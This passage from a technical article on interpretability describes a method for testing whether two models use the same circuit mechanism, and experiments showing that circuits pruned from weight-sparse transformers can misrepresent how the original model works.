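3. By this measure, ask whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. Count the number of times the answer is yes, *s*.
4. Repeat this *n* times and compute 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

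Each round has two questions. If the models use different mechanisms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If they use the same mechanism, about half the answers should be yes, so *s*/*n* is 1 and the score is 1. If 70 per cent of the answers were yes, the score would be 0.6.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers gave little indication of how they worked. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

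On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes.

The method needs a reliable circuit to begin with, because it generates variants by changing everything else. It also compares activations only through linear transformations, so it could miss a mechanism that two models represent in more complicated ways. The theory has a further limit, which takes the form of a bound:

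distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

Here κ is the largest distance between any two implementations of an interpretation. A vague interpretation allows very different implementations, which makes κ large and the bound uninformative. "Output the name that is not repeated" could describe both the published IOI circuit and the three-edge path. The more detailed "Find the position of the repeated name and direct attention away from it" probably describes only the published circuit. So whether the two count as one mechanism depends on how detailed a description we want.

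Sun and Toneva compared different models, not alternative circuits within one model. Applying their method to a pair of circuits with little overlap would require variants that preserve each circuit separately. The activations would also have to come from the isolated circuits, because otherwise both sets of activations would reflect the same full model.

### A readable circuit that does not match the model

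Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make circuits easier to understand. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained such models by forcing most of the weights to be zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for simple tasks. These circuits are often easy to read, but later experiments with the same approach showed that such circuits can still misrepresent the model.

One task was to complete a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The pruned circuit used a head that, in the original model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed everything that feeds the head's queries and keys, so the head's attention became uniform. The circuit still worked because the value inputs it kept were active on names and nearly inactive on other words. This is a kind of functional path preservation, since the name's gender reached the output, but the circuit lacked the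 attention pattern that the model uses to select the name.

Other components had different roles in the circuit than in the original model. In a punctuation task, one node in the circuit was active on questions and nearly inactive on statements, and it influenced the score of the question mark. In the original model, the same node did not distinguish questions from statements. Intervening on the circuit alone would have confirmed the wrong explanation of the node's role, so comparing its activations with those in the original model was essential.

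Pruning could even find a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10. A search with enough components to choose from can therefore assemble a behaviour that the model itself does not have.

Part of the explanation may be the final LayerNorm, which magnifies the signals left in a pruned model just as it does after an ablation. When the researchers fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform as well. Fixing the scaling made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so it is only a partial solution. The researchers also used zero ablation, which generally produced smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than mean ablation.

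The clearest disagreement came from a simplified IOI task with two people, in which the final pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could always choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

Of 100 runs of the search from different starting points, 77 found circuits that performed well. On prompts in which both people had the same gender, the original model still gave the right answer 81 per cent of the time, but many of these circuits gave that answer almost no probability. Those circuits relied on the second person in the prompt, while the model must have relied mainly on the first.
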